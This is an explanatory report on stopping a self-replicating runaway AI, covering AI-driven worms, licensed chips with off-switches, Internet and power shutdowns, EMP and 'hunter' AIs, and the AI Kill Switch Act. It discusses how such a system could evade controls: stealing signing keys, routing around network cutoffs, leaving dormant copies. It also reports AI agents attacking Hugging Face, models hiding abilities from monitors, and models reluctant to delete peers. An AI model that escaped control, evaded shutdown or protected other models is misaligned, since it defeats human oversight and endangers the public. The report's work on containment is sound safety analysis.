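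An AI agent could also repair itself. Sality kept the same weaknesses for two decades because its operator could not easily replace copies that had already spread. WannaCry could not detect that a web address was stopping it and remove the check. An AI agent might do both, and OpenAI's agents found a new way to communicate within days of losing the old one. cleverhans, a research group that studies the security of machine learning, has built an experimental worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. Patching one flaw blocks an ordinary worm that relies on it, but would not be enough to stop a worm like this.

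The same experiment shows why an AI worm may be easier to stop. Its model needs a graphics chip, which many of the infected machines lack, so they send their prompts to infected machines that have one. If defenders recover the machines with graphics chips, the rest lose access to the model, much as a botnet stops receiving orders when police seize the server that sends them. This helps defenders less if many infected machines have graphics chips, or if the worm can use a model that someone else hosts.

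AI systems are also harder to spread because of their size. In the Palisade tests, Live Science reports, an agent had to copy a weights file of about 119 gigabytes to each new machine. In the same article, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI at HIM Business School, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". The WannaCry worm's program was under 4 megabytes, about 30,000 times smaller, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could send it in less than two seconds.

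Conficker could stay on a home computer for years if the owner noticed nothing wrong. A large model would mostly run in data centres with technical staff, so an outbreak might be more like that of the Morris worm, which experts removed in days.

Coreflood gives a rough idea of how quickly a good stop order works. Requests from US computers halved about every three days, so a program that doubled faster than that could have outgrown the clean-up. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time close to three days on household devices. In data centres, Air and colleagues' agents made each copy within an hour, so defenders there would have to act much faster than they did against Coreflood, or keep the system from getting more machines.

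## Chips and data centres that can be switched off from outside

Defenders who cannot find every copy of a runaway system might still be able to limit the machines it can use. Anyone can copy a file of weights, but making an advanced chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars. Several researchers have therefore proposed building an off switch into the chip, so that a model would run only while its chip had permission to work.

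### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

- It is detectable, because large AI projects need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because a seller or a government can keep a physical object away from someone.
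- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Very few firms can make it.

AI chip design has become less concentrated since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chip design at over 90%. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of computing capacity. Part of the drop comes from a wider definition, because the newer figures also count chips designed by Google and Amazon. A rule about chip design would now have to cover several companies.

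Chip manufacturing is as concentrated as before. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain and supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

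Sastry and colleagues make this case mainly for governing how companies train models. They concede that running a single copy takes relatively little computing power, so it is extremely difficult to detect where copies are running. Controls on chips are therefore better suited to limiting a large number of copies than to finding the last one.

### A chip that needs permission to run

In January 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND both described "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date digital licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain count of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it with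 a secret signing key. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. On starting, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that operates it, carries the manufacturer's signature. This keeps out altered firmware that would skip the later steps.
2. It checks that the regulator's signature on the licence is valid, that the licence names this chip, and that the number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
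3. It permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip works.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until it has another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip does not need a network connection, since its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down.

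A licensed chip runs only as long as someone keeps renewing its licence. A remote stop command, by contrast, has to reach the chip and get past whatever controls the machine. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose licensing because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. If a runaway system blocked the regulator's messages, it would also block the renewals, and its chips would stop when their licences ran out.

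| What happens | With a remote stop command | With a keep-alive signal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone blocks the message | The chip keeps running | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Nobody knows where the chip is | The command may never arrive | The chip stops once the authority stops renewing its licence |
| The authority's own service fails | The chip keeps running | Every chip stops when its licence runs out |
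| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop every chip | The thief can keep any chip running |
| The authority loses the signing key | It can no longer stop any chip | Every chip eventually stops for good |

However, a licence does not depend on what the chip is running. If a runaway system breaks into a company's data centre, the company will keep renewing the licences without knowing that an intruder is using the chips. The keep-alive signal helps only after someone has noticed the problem and decided which licences to withhold.

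If the authority cannot tell which chips are affected, it could withhold every licence and issue new ones to owners who have inspected their machines. Owners would have to come forward to get their chips working again, so investigators would no longer have to find each copy. But owners of clean machines would lose service too, and inspections could miss copies.

### What a false alarm or a lost key would cost

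Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop if it did not arrive. This could interrupt a system that needs 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. But each chip would depend on 525,600 messages a year. If one message in a million went missing at random, a chip would stop about once every two years, and a training run on 100,000 chips would lose one about every ten minutes. Designers could let a chip miss several messages in a row before stopping, which would protect against random losses but not against a long outage at the authority.

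A false alarm that switched off all the world's AI chips would waste about $55 million to $88 million of computing time in an hour, or $9 billion to $15 billion in a week. These estimates assume rental prices of $2.50 to $4 per chip per hour and a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100s equalled roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They exclude the harm to people and businesses that depended on the chips.

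Losing the signing key could be much worse. Petrie's 2025 design builds the matching verification key into the circuit, so nobody can replace it. If the authority destroyed its signing key and every backup, the chips would never work again. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, replacing the whole 2025 stock would cost about $750 billion. Newer chips give more computing power per dollar, which would lower the cost, but factories could not make the replacements quickly. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, replacing all the capacity ever sold would take about 13 months of production at the latest rate.

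If someone stole a key, the chips would keep working, but the thief could issue licences for them indefinitely, and the authority could no longer turn them off. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that an authority has time to recover from an outage. This would slow an emergency stop. If licences last a week and expire on staggered days, six sevenths of the chips will still be running a day after the authority stops renewing licences. A system that copies itself every hour could spread to many more machines in that day. Still, unless owners have stockpiled licences, all the licensed chips will stop by the end of the week, however fast the system copies itself.

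### From firmware to sealed cases

The quickest design to introduce uses only firmware. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six months, and that in the best case both new chips and those already sold could have it within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already checks firmware signatures and blocks a return to older versions. It is less clear whether the chip has enough secure memory to record used licences. The firmware would be vulnerable to someone with the equipment to alter the chip physically.

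Petrie's 2025 design addresses that weakness by placing thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each block generates a random number and needs a licence signed for that number, so an old licence won't work. Each block also does a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data, and stops if it has no valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5% to an H100's transistor count. But manufacturers would have to build the blocks into new chips, which Petrie, drawing on the CNAS report, expected in an earlier paper to take two to four years.

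*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a sealed case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. The second processor could enforce rules that change over time, and would block the chip unless a firmware update was installed at regular intervals, such as every three months. Three months is much too long to wait in an emergency, though the authority could shorten the interval in advance.

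The second processor could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the case, as in confidential computing, except that the chip's owner could not turn the encryption off. This would hinder a runaway system more than the three-month update would, because copied weights would not run on ordinary machines.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets different requirements for the case depending on its purpose. If the aim is only to verify how people have used the chips, the case needs only to show whether someone has tampered with it. If the aim is to control future use, the case must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the strongest security to take several years to develop.

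### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Governments are closer to tracking chips than to licensing them. In one method, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows.

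In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call for "compute security", which means knowing where high-end chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use geolocation. Hendrycks and colleagues think adding geolocation to firmware is a well-defined technical task, but that enforcing export controls and verifying that owners have taken obsolete chips out of use will be harder.

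The US Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips before export. This would not necessarily mean changing the chips, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also accept periodic inspections, or certificates from a US-based company that controls the chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. By 9 December 2026 it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*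 (2026). The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to put the main requirements in place, Legis1 reports, so they would be due around June 2027.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says that Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was running in.

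The Act would do little to stop a runaway system. Locating a chip does not switch it off, though an authority could refuse to license a chip that had moved. The Act applies to exports, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

### Off switches that several countries control

A licence that needs several signatures would let countries share an off switch. Requiring more signatures on a licence makes the chips easier to halt, whereas requiring more on a stop command makes them harder to halt. If five countries must all sign each licence, any one of them can halt everyone's chips by refusing. If any three of the five are enough, it takes three refusals.

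Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for large training runs and compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. They warn that it would give enormous power to every party with a veto. They consider the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

Petrie and colleagues propose letting participating countries set the rules inside each sealed case, with changes requiring signatures from key states or a large majority. Then even a powerful country could not abandon the rules on its existing chips. It could still leave the agreement gradually by making ordinary chips again.

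Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple model to examine when countries would keep to the agreement. It holds if a country that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, if racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. The figures make sense if the existing balance is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, because breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, roughly the same as keeping it. A government that valued winning more highly, or thought catastrophe less likely, would have reason to leave.

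Countries would also have to trust the hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the chip designs, monitoring the factories and taking sample chips apart to check that they match the designs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that, without any agreement, rival states would threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, including by attacking data centres.

### Objections from Nvidia, China and others

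China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors, and that a single control point is always a bad idea. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government developed in the 1990s to allow access to encrypted telephone calls. Researchers found security flaws in it.

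Reber's objection still applies to a licensing system, because an attacker who disabled the licensing service could stop every chip that relied on it. Supporters can reply that the system need not be secret and that a stolen licence key cannot by itself switch anything off, but neither point removes this risk. Sastry and colleagues share this concern and add that a misaligned AI system might exploit such a mechanism. They would limit it to cases where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

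China would still have reason for suspicion if the design were published but only the United States held the signing keys. Chinese buyers would then have another reason to prefer Huawei. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. This argument is more convincing for countries that trust the United States than for China.

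Petrie's security blocks would be difficult to tamper with. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of disabling each block without damaging the chip, the chance of disabling all of 1,000 blocks would be about 37%, and with 10,000 blocks it would be about one in 22,000. These odds do not apply to a flaw that every block shares, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. A runaway system without human helpers could not cut into a chip, so it would be more likely to look for software flaws or try to steal the signing key.

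Manufacturers can also remove their own restrictions by mistake, as Nvidia did in March 2021 when it released a driver that lifted the cryptocurrency mining limit on one of its graphics cards.

Chips outside the scheme are a bigger problem than tampering. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, none with Petrie's security blocks. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install licensing firmware, or make it a condition of buying more chips. Companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators might comply, but smugglers would not. Epoch AI's central estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s has been smuggled into China, enough to hold a copy of a trillion-parameter model at each of about 50,000 separate sites.

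Sastry and colleagues want to exempt consumer hardware, mainly to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary computer users. But a system that could keep running on gaming cards would not need a licence, and this gap is growing as small models improve.

### Which copies a licence could stop, and when

| Stage of spread | What chip licences would add | Which copies could keep running |
|---|---|---|
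| 1. Hosted by the developer | A way to stop the model if the developer cannot or will not | Those on chips without licensing |
| 2. On a few known outside machines | A way to stop those machines without their owners' help | Those on chips without licensing, or with stockpiled licences |
| 3. Held by many independent people | A way to stop large users, though it would also stop lawful ones | Those on gaming cards and other exempt hardware |
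| 4. On unknown machines | A way to stop hidden data-centre chips by withholding all licences until owners inspect their machines | Those that inspections miss, and those on exempt, smuggled or foreign-made chips |

If governments and manufacturers decided on firmware licences in early 2027 and Petrie's best-case estimate held, cooperative owners could have them by early 2028. Security blocks would reach new chips between 2029 and 2031 on the two-to-four-year estimate. Sealed cases with internationally agreed rules would probably take longer, because countries would have to negotiate the rules as well as build the cases.

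If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the security blocks, those chips would make up 60% of total capacity after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. But the older chips would remain until they wore out or their owners scrapped them. Those sold by the end of 2025 could alone hold a trillion-parameter model at about 1.7 million sites.

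## Internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulse and AI sent to hunt AI

Some copies would keep running on chips outside any licensing scheme. If nobody could find them all, a government might try to cut the connections between machines, destroy the machines' electronics, or release other software to delete the copies. Vermeer examined these three options for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). All three are meant to work everywhere at once, unlike the local cutoffs Vermeer later discussed with Hall.

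Vermeer assumes that a runaway system has spread around the world, or soon will, and that the authorities expect it to cause an imminent catastrophe that threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. In this scenario, the United States has to act quickly and alone because there is no time to start negotiating with other countries. Vermeer therefore does not consider local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and also set aside missile strikes and high-powered microwaves, which seemed hard to use on a global scale.

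Experts disagree about whether a system could spread that far. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole Internet within six to twelve months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called worldwide spread "completely unrealistic" because the best models need massive data centres and few places can host them. Thickstun would find the fear more realistic given evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Air and colleagues had published such evidence four months earlier, though the models their agents installed needed only one or two chips.

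Thickstun's argument still applies to the largest models. If such a system could run only in a few data centres, governments could shut those down one at a time instead of taking global measures. But they would have to know which ones. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that a system might run on an outside provider's hardware without the knowledge of the people paying for that hardware.

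### Disconnecting the Internet

The Internet is made up of many separately run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they send traffic accordingly. The largest operators, known as Tier 1 providers, form the backbone. If they all withdrew their announcements at nearly the same time, almost the entire Internet would become unreachable, because other networks would no longer have routes for their traffic.

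To do this alone, the US government would need to control nearly every Tier 1 provider at once. No published list of them exists, and Vermeer expects that most are outside the United States. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it. Controlling only the American providers might be enough to isolate the United States from the rest of the world.

A security extension to BGP offers another way to block traffic. Networks that use it reject routes without a valid certificate, so whoever controlled the certificates could revoke those of the backbone providers. But few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing security programme, only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version.

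The domain name system may be an easier target. It translates domain names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Each root server exists in many copies, so the operators would have to shut down nearly 2,000 machines around the world.

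Even then, domain names would keep working for a while because other servers store recent answers. Vermeer expects most look-ups to fail only after about a day. In that time, a system that copied itself every hour could double its number of copies 24 times if it found enough machines.

A capable system might also avoid both measures. It does not need names if it already has the numerical addresses, and Vermeer points out that the name system exists for people's convenience. If the backbone providers withdrew their routes, the system might arrange others through smaller networks and machines it controlled. Vermeer considers it unrealistic to assume that a highly capable system could not do this. The measures would work better against less capable systems, which might depend on the ordinary routes and names, but those are also the systems against which such measures are least needed.

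Physically disconnecting the equipment would be harder to get around. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 Internet exchange points. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are in use or planned, carry over 99% of Internet traffic between continents. Traffic is concentrated at a few large exchanges, including Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo. Data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, handled an estimated 50–70% of all Internet traffic in 2016. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

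Complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still use satellites and the private links that large companies have built between their networks. In NYU Tandon's *What would it take to shut down the entire internet?*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos compares the task to closing every road in the world.

A partial shutdown would hinder copying more than communication. If two sites were left with a connection of 10 megabits per second, sending the terabyte of weights for a trillion-parameter model would take more than nine days, and the 13.5 gigabytes of the compressed 27-billion-parameter model three hours. A 10-kilobyte message would still arrive in a fraction of a second. Existing copies could therefore keep coordinating after the largest models had almost stopped spreading between sites. Copying inside a data centre would continue, because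 machines there do not need the Internet to reach one another. Agents that depend on a model hosted elsewhere would stop if they lost their connection to it.

None of these methods removes a single copy. Vermeer stresses that people would have to eradicate the system by some other means and organise this without the Internet. They would also lose many of the tools that earlier clean-ups relied on. Without a network, the authorities could not have sent stop commands to Coreflood, and without the domain name system, copies of WannaCry could not have looked up the web address that stopped them. Chip licences would still run out, but owners of clean machines could not request new ones by email.

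Shutting down the Internet to stop an AI would do severe damage, because financial systems, industrial controls, traffic control and public safety all depend on it. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. A shutdown would affect far more systems, and engineers could not use the Internet to repair them.

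### Nuclear explosions high above the ground

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and other conductors. In a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Vermeer considers using such explosions to destroy the electronics a runaway system needs.

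The part of the pulse that does most damage to electronics can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. A conductor one centimetre long would then have 500 volts across it (50,000 × 0.01), which could ruin small components attached to it. Longer wires pick up more energy. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, leaving about 50 volts across the same conductor. Large data centres may offer this protection, and many devices have some defence against static electricity. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly increases the peak field.

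Nobody knows how much equipment would fail under real conditions, and Vermeer sees no way to find out without setting off a pulse. If the electronics survived, the explosions might still damage the power grid. Grid damage would not necessarily stop the AI system either, because data centres have backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

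Covering a large area would also take many weapons. One explosion at the best height produces more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States is about 8 million square kilometres, so covering it would take about 80 explosions if their areas fitted together perfectly. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and all of it about 1,500. The explosions could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which needs an unknown time to recover before the next.

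An electromagnetic pulse attack would take far fewer nuclear weapons if governments aimed only at known data centres. But if they knew where the system was running, they could cut the power there instead, with much less damage and no nuclear explosions.

The pulse would also have to harm the system more than it harmed people's ability to fight back. If the system recovered from stored backups, people would face it without much of their own electricity, computing and communications. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating, although the explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions could be met, especially if the pulse had to work worldwide.

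### Software sent to compete with a system or delete it

Vermeer's third option is to release AI tools that spread from machine to machine as the runaway system does. One kind, which Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would fill each machine with useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the runaway system. It would also keep modifying itself so that the system could not easily remove it.

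Ideally, digital vermin would have their own kill switch. Vermeer regards this as optional, partly because the runaway system might find the switch and use it. Without one, people would release a program they could not recall, and it would take computing power from hospitals and power companies as well as from its target. Vox compares this to the cane toads that people brought to Australia in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles but killed many other animals.

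A "hunter/killer AI" would instead find and delete copies of the runaway system. It is the only option in the paper meant to eradicate the system without destroying the hardware. It might also keep up if the number of copies doubled every hour, which people working machine by machine could not do.

It is hard to make a hunter strong enough while keeping it under control. To catch a system that adapts and breaks into new machines, a hunter would need similar abilities and the freedom to use them without waiting for a person. Any restriction could give its target an advantage, but without restrictions the hunter might itself become a runaway system. Vermeer suggests that other AI systems could supervise it, but warns that this might also make it too weak, and that strength and control may be incompatible.

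A hunter would have an important advantage in computing power. Governments could give it whole data centres, while the runaway system might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. A hunter with 10,000 H100 chips would have about 250 times the computing power of the whole Kimwolf botnet. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, provided that more computing power makes an AI system more capable. The advantage would be smaller against a system that had taken over data centres. Extra computing power would also not guarantee that the hunter could get into a machine, since the runaway system could repair the flaw it had used to get in.

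The conflict between making a hunter AI strong and keeping it under control is less serious on machines whose owners cooperate. These owners can install the hunter themselves and give it the access it needs, as they do with antivirus software, so it does not have to break in or decide where to go next. Removing copies from hostile or abandoned machines would still require a more dangerous hunter that can do both.

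The peer preservation experiment suggests that a hunter built from a language model might also be unwilling to delete another model. Developers would need to test a hunter for this before an emergency, preferably against the kind of model it would have to delete.

Nate Soares, a co-author of "Corrigibility", told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as a real test of the idea, and says it "came up short". The case is weak evidence against hunter AIs, because nobody used one. Hugging Face's staff did use language models in their defence, and their main difficulty with these models was that the commercial ones refused to help.

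Better access could have solved that problem. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) proposes making the best models widely available for tasks such as finding flaws and reviewing code, with tighter controls on features that enable large attacks, such as unsupervised Internet connections. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) also calls for investment in defensive AI systems. Neither proposal requires releasing self-spreading software.

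### Preparing to separate networks

Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a system that has spread worldwide, although AI tools look somewhat more promising than the others. If countries planned together beforehand, they could respond quickly at the local, regional and national levels, and no government would have to attempt a global response alone. Prevention matters most, because there may be no effective remedy. Vermeer told Vox that an extinction-level catastrophe was unlikely, but that loss of control was likely enough to justify preparing for it.

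If a crisis came anyway, Vermeer would combine the methods: AI tools could attack the system first, an Internet shutdown could then limit its spread, and a nuclear pulse would be the last resort. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, puts containment first. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, argues that AI hunters are better for cleaning up afterwards, because they cannot cut off a system's power, chips or connections as quickly as a shutdown can.

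If defenders release a hunter AI before shutting down the internet, it can use the network to reach its targets, but the system it is chasing can use the network too. Shutting down the internet first slows that system but also stops the hunter from traveling. Defenders could avoid this choice by installing hunters in each part of the network before separating the parts, but only if they have prepared in advance.

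Gruetzemacher also disputes the need for a complete shutdown. Disrupting even part of the network would hinder a system, though the system would probably keep spreading elsewhere. The framework matches the response to the severity of the incident, and distinguishes systems that deliberately resist people from accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise.

| Severity | Response to a system that resists | Response to an accident |
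|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular machines | Automatic kill switches and checks that require a person's approval |
| Class 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, and denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, and dividing national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries, and cutting links between them |

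A government should move to a higher class only when the incident threatens about as much harm as the response would cause. In an accident, breaking the connection may end the problem, so an automatic circuit breaker that people can quickly reset makes sense. Against a system that resists, Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until investigators verified that the threat was gone.

Dividing the network could also make removal easier. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, says in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that defenders facing an AI-driven worm would have to stop all its copies at the same time, device by device. Any copy they missed could reinfect the machines they had cleaned. If the copies cannot spread between parts of the network, defenders can clean one part at a time.

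Suppose defenders divide a network into ten regions and have an independent 90% chance of removing every copy of the AI from each. The chance that they succeed in all ten is 35% (0.9¹⁰). If the regions are still connected, copies left in one can spread back to the others. If the regions are kept separate, an average of nine will be clean, and those can reconnect to each other while work continues in the rest. But investigators have to know which regions still have copies, and Gruetzemacher warns that a system might leave dormant copies that start again once people relax the restrictions. Data centres could restart in a restricted "safe mode" while investigators check them. In the worst case, people might have to replace the network and computing equipment.

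Some countries are already building networks that they can separate from the global internet. According to Punktum dk, which runs Denmark's .dk domain, Russia and Iran want the state to control every connection to the outside, and the Russian network is meant to work without the global name system or international exchange points. Such a country could isolate itself much faster than one with many private connections. But its network might keep running if the United States shut down the root servers, so copies of the AI there could continue to communicate. Punktum dk warns that authoritarian governments can use these controls to isolate their own people.

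Democratic countries would need a different arrangement. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests fitting Internet equipment with mechanical breakers that would cut the power automatically in an emergency, so that neither governments nor companies would choose when to act. Automatic breakers would remove the delay, but a false alarm could cause the same damage as a deliberate shutdown. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers them generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures.

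Even a regional disconnection would require the help of many companies. Colgan and colleagues note that US authorities would have to reach numerous private operators, and that leaving a single path open could make the order fail. They think cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can establish itself elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order.

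*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure analysis from October 2026, adds that shutting down the original system might not halt a process that other people and systems had already carried further. It therefore treats an off switch as most useful within a wider plan for intervening. Such a plan would include making the shutdown survivable. Gruetzemacher recommends securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity beforehand, which would reduce the harm and make leaders more willing to act in time. Power stations should also keep a physical off switch that no one can disable over a network.

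Gruetzemacher thinks these preparations are politically easier than slowing AI development, because most of them would also help in other disasters. Even with them, one government could not contain copies running in several countries without the other countries' help, unless it was prepared to violate their sovereignty.

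## Who may order a shutdown, and whether the order would come in time

If the owners of the machines don't act on their own, someone with legal authority has to order them to. In June 2026, the Commerce Department in effect shut down two Anthropic models with an order based on export controls, which restrict what technology foreigners may receive. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in response, according to Small Wars Journal, that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard.

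Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they object that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" and point out that nothing requires the developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene.

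### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives lists as H.R. 9917, would apply to a company only if it meets three tests:

- Developing the AI system took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- The company runs the system, or a product that contains it, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar.
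- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to issue rules for these companies within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Each company would need the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

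A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
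- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires serious harm, so DHS could act before anyone was hurt. But to issue an emergency order, it would have to determine that an incident had already occurred, and a credible risk of one would not be enough.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order a response in proportion to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, tell users how it affected them, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. This check looks like one of the bill's more useful provisions, given that OpenAI overlooked a running version of its prototype in July. The company would also have to preserve the weights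 because investigators need them, so the order would stop the system without eradicating it.

Violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would far exceed the revenue it kept by refusing. Daily revenue exceeds the maximum fine only if the company earns more than $7.3 billion a year. DHS could impose fines only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but it could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

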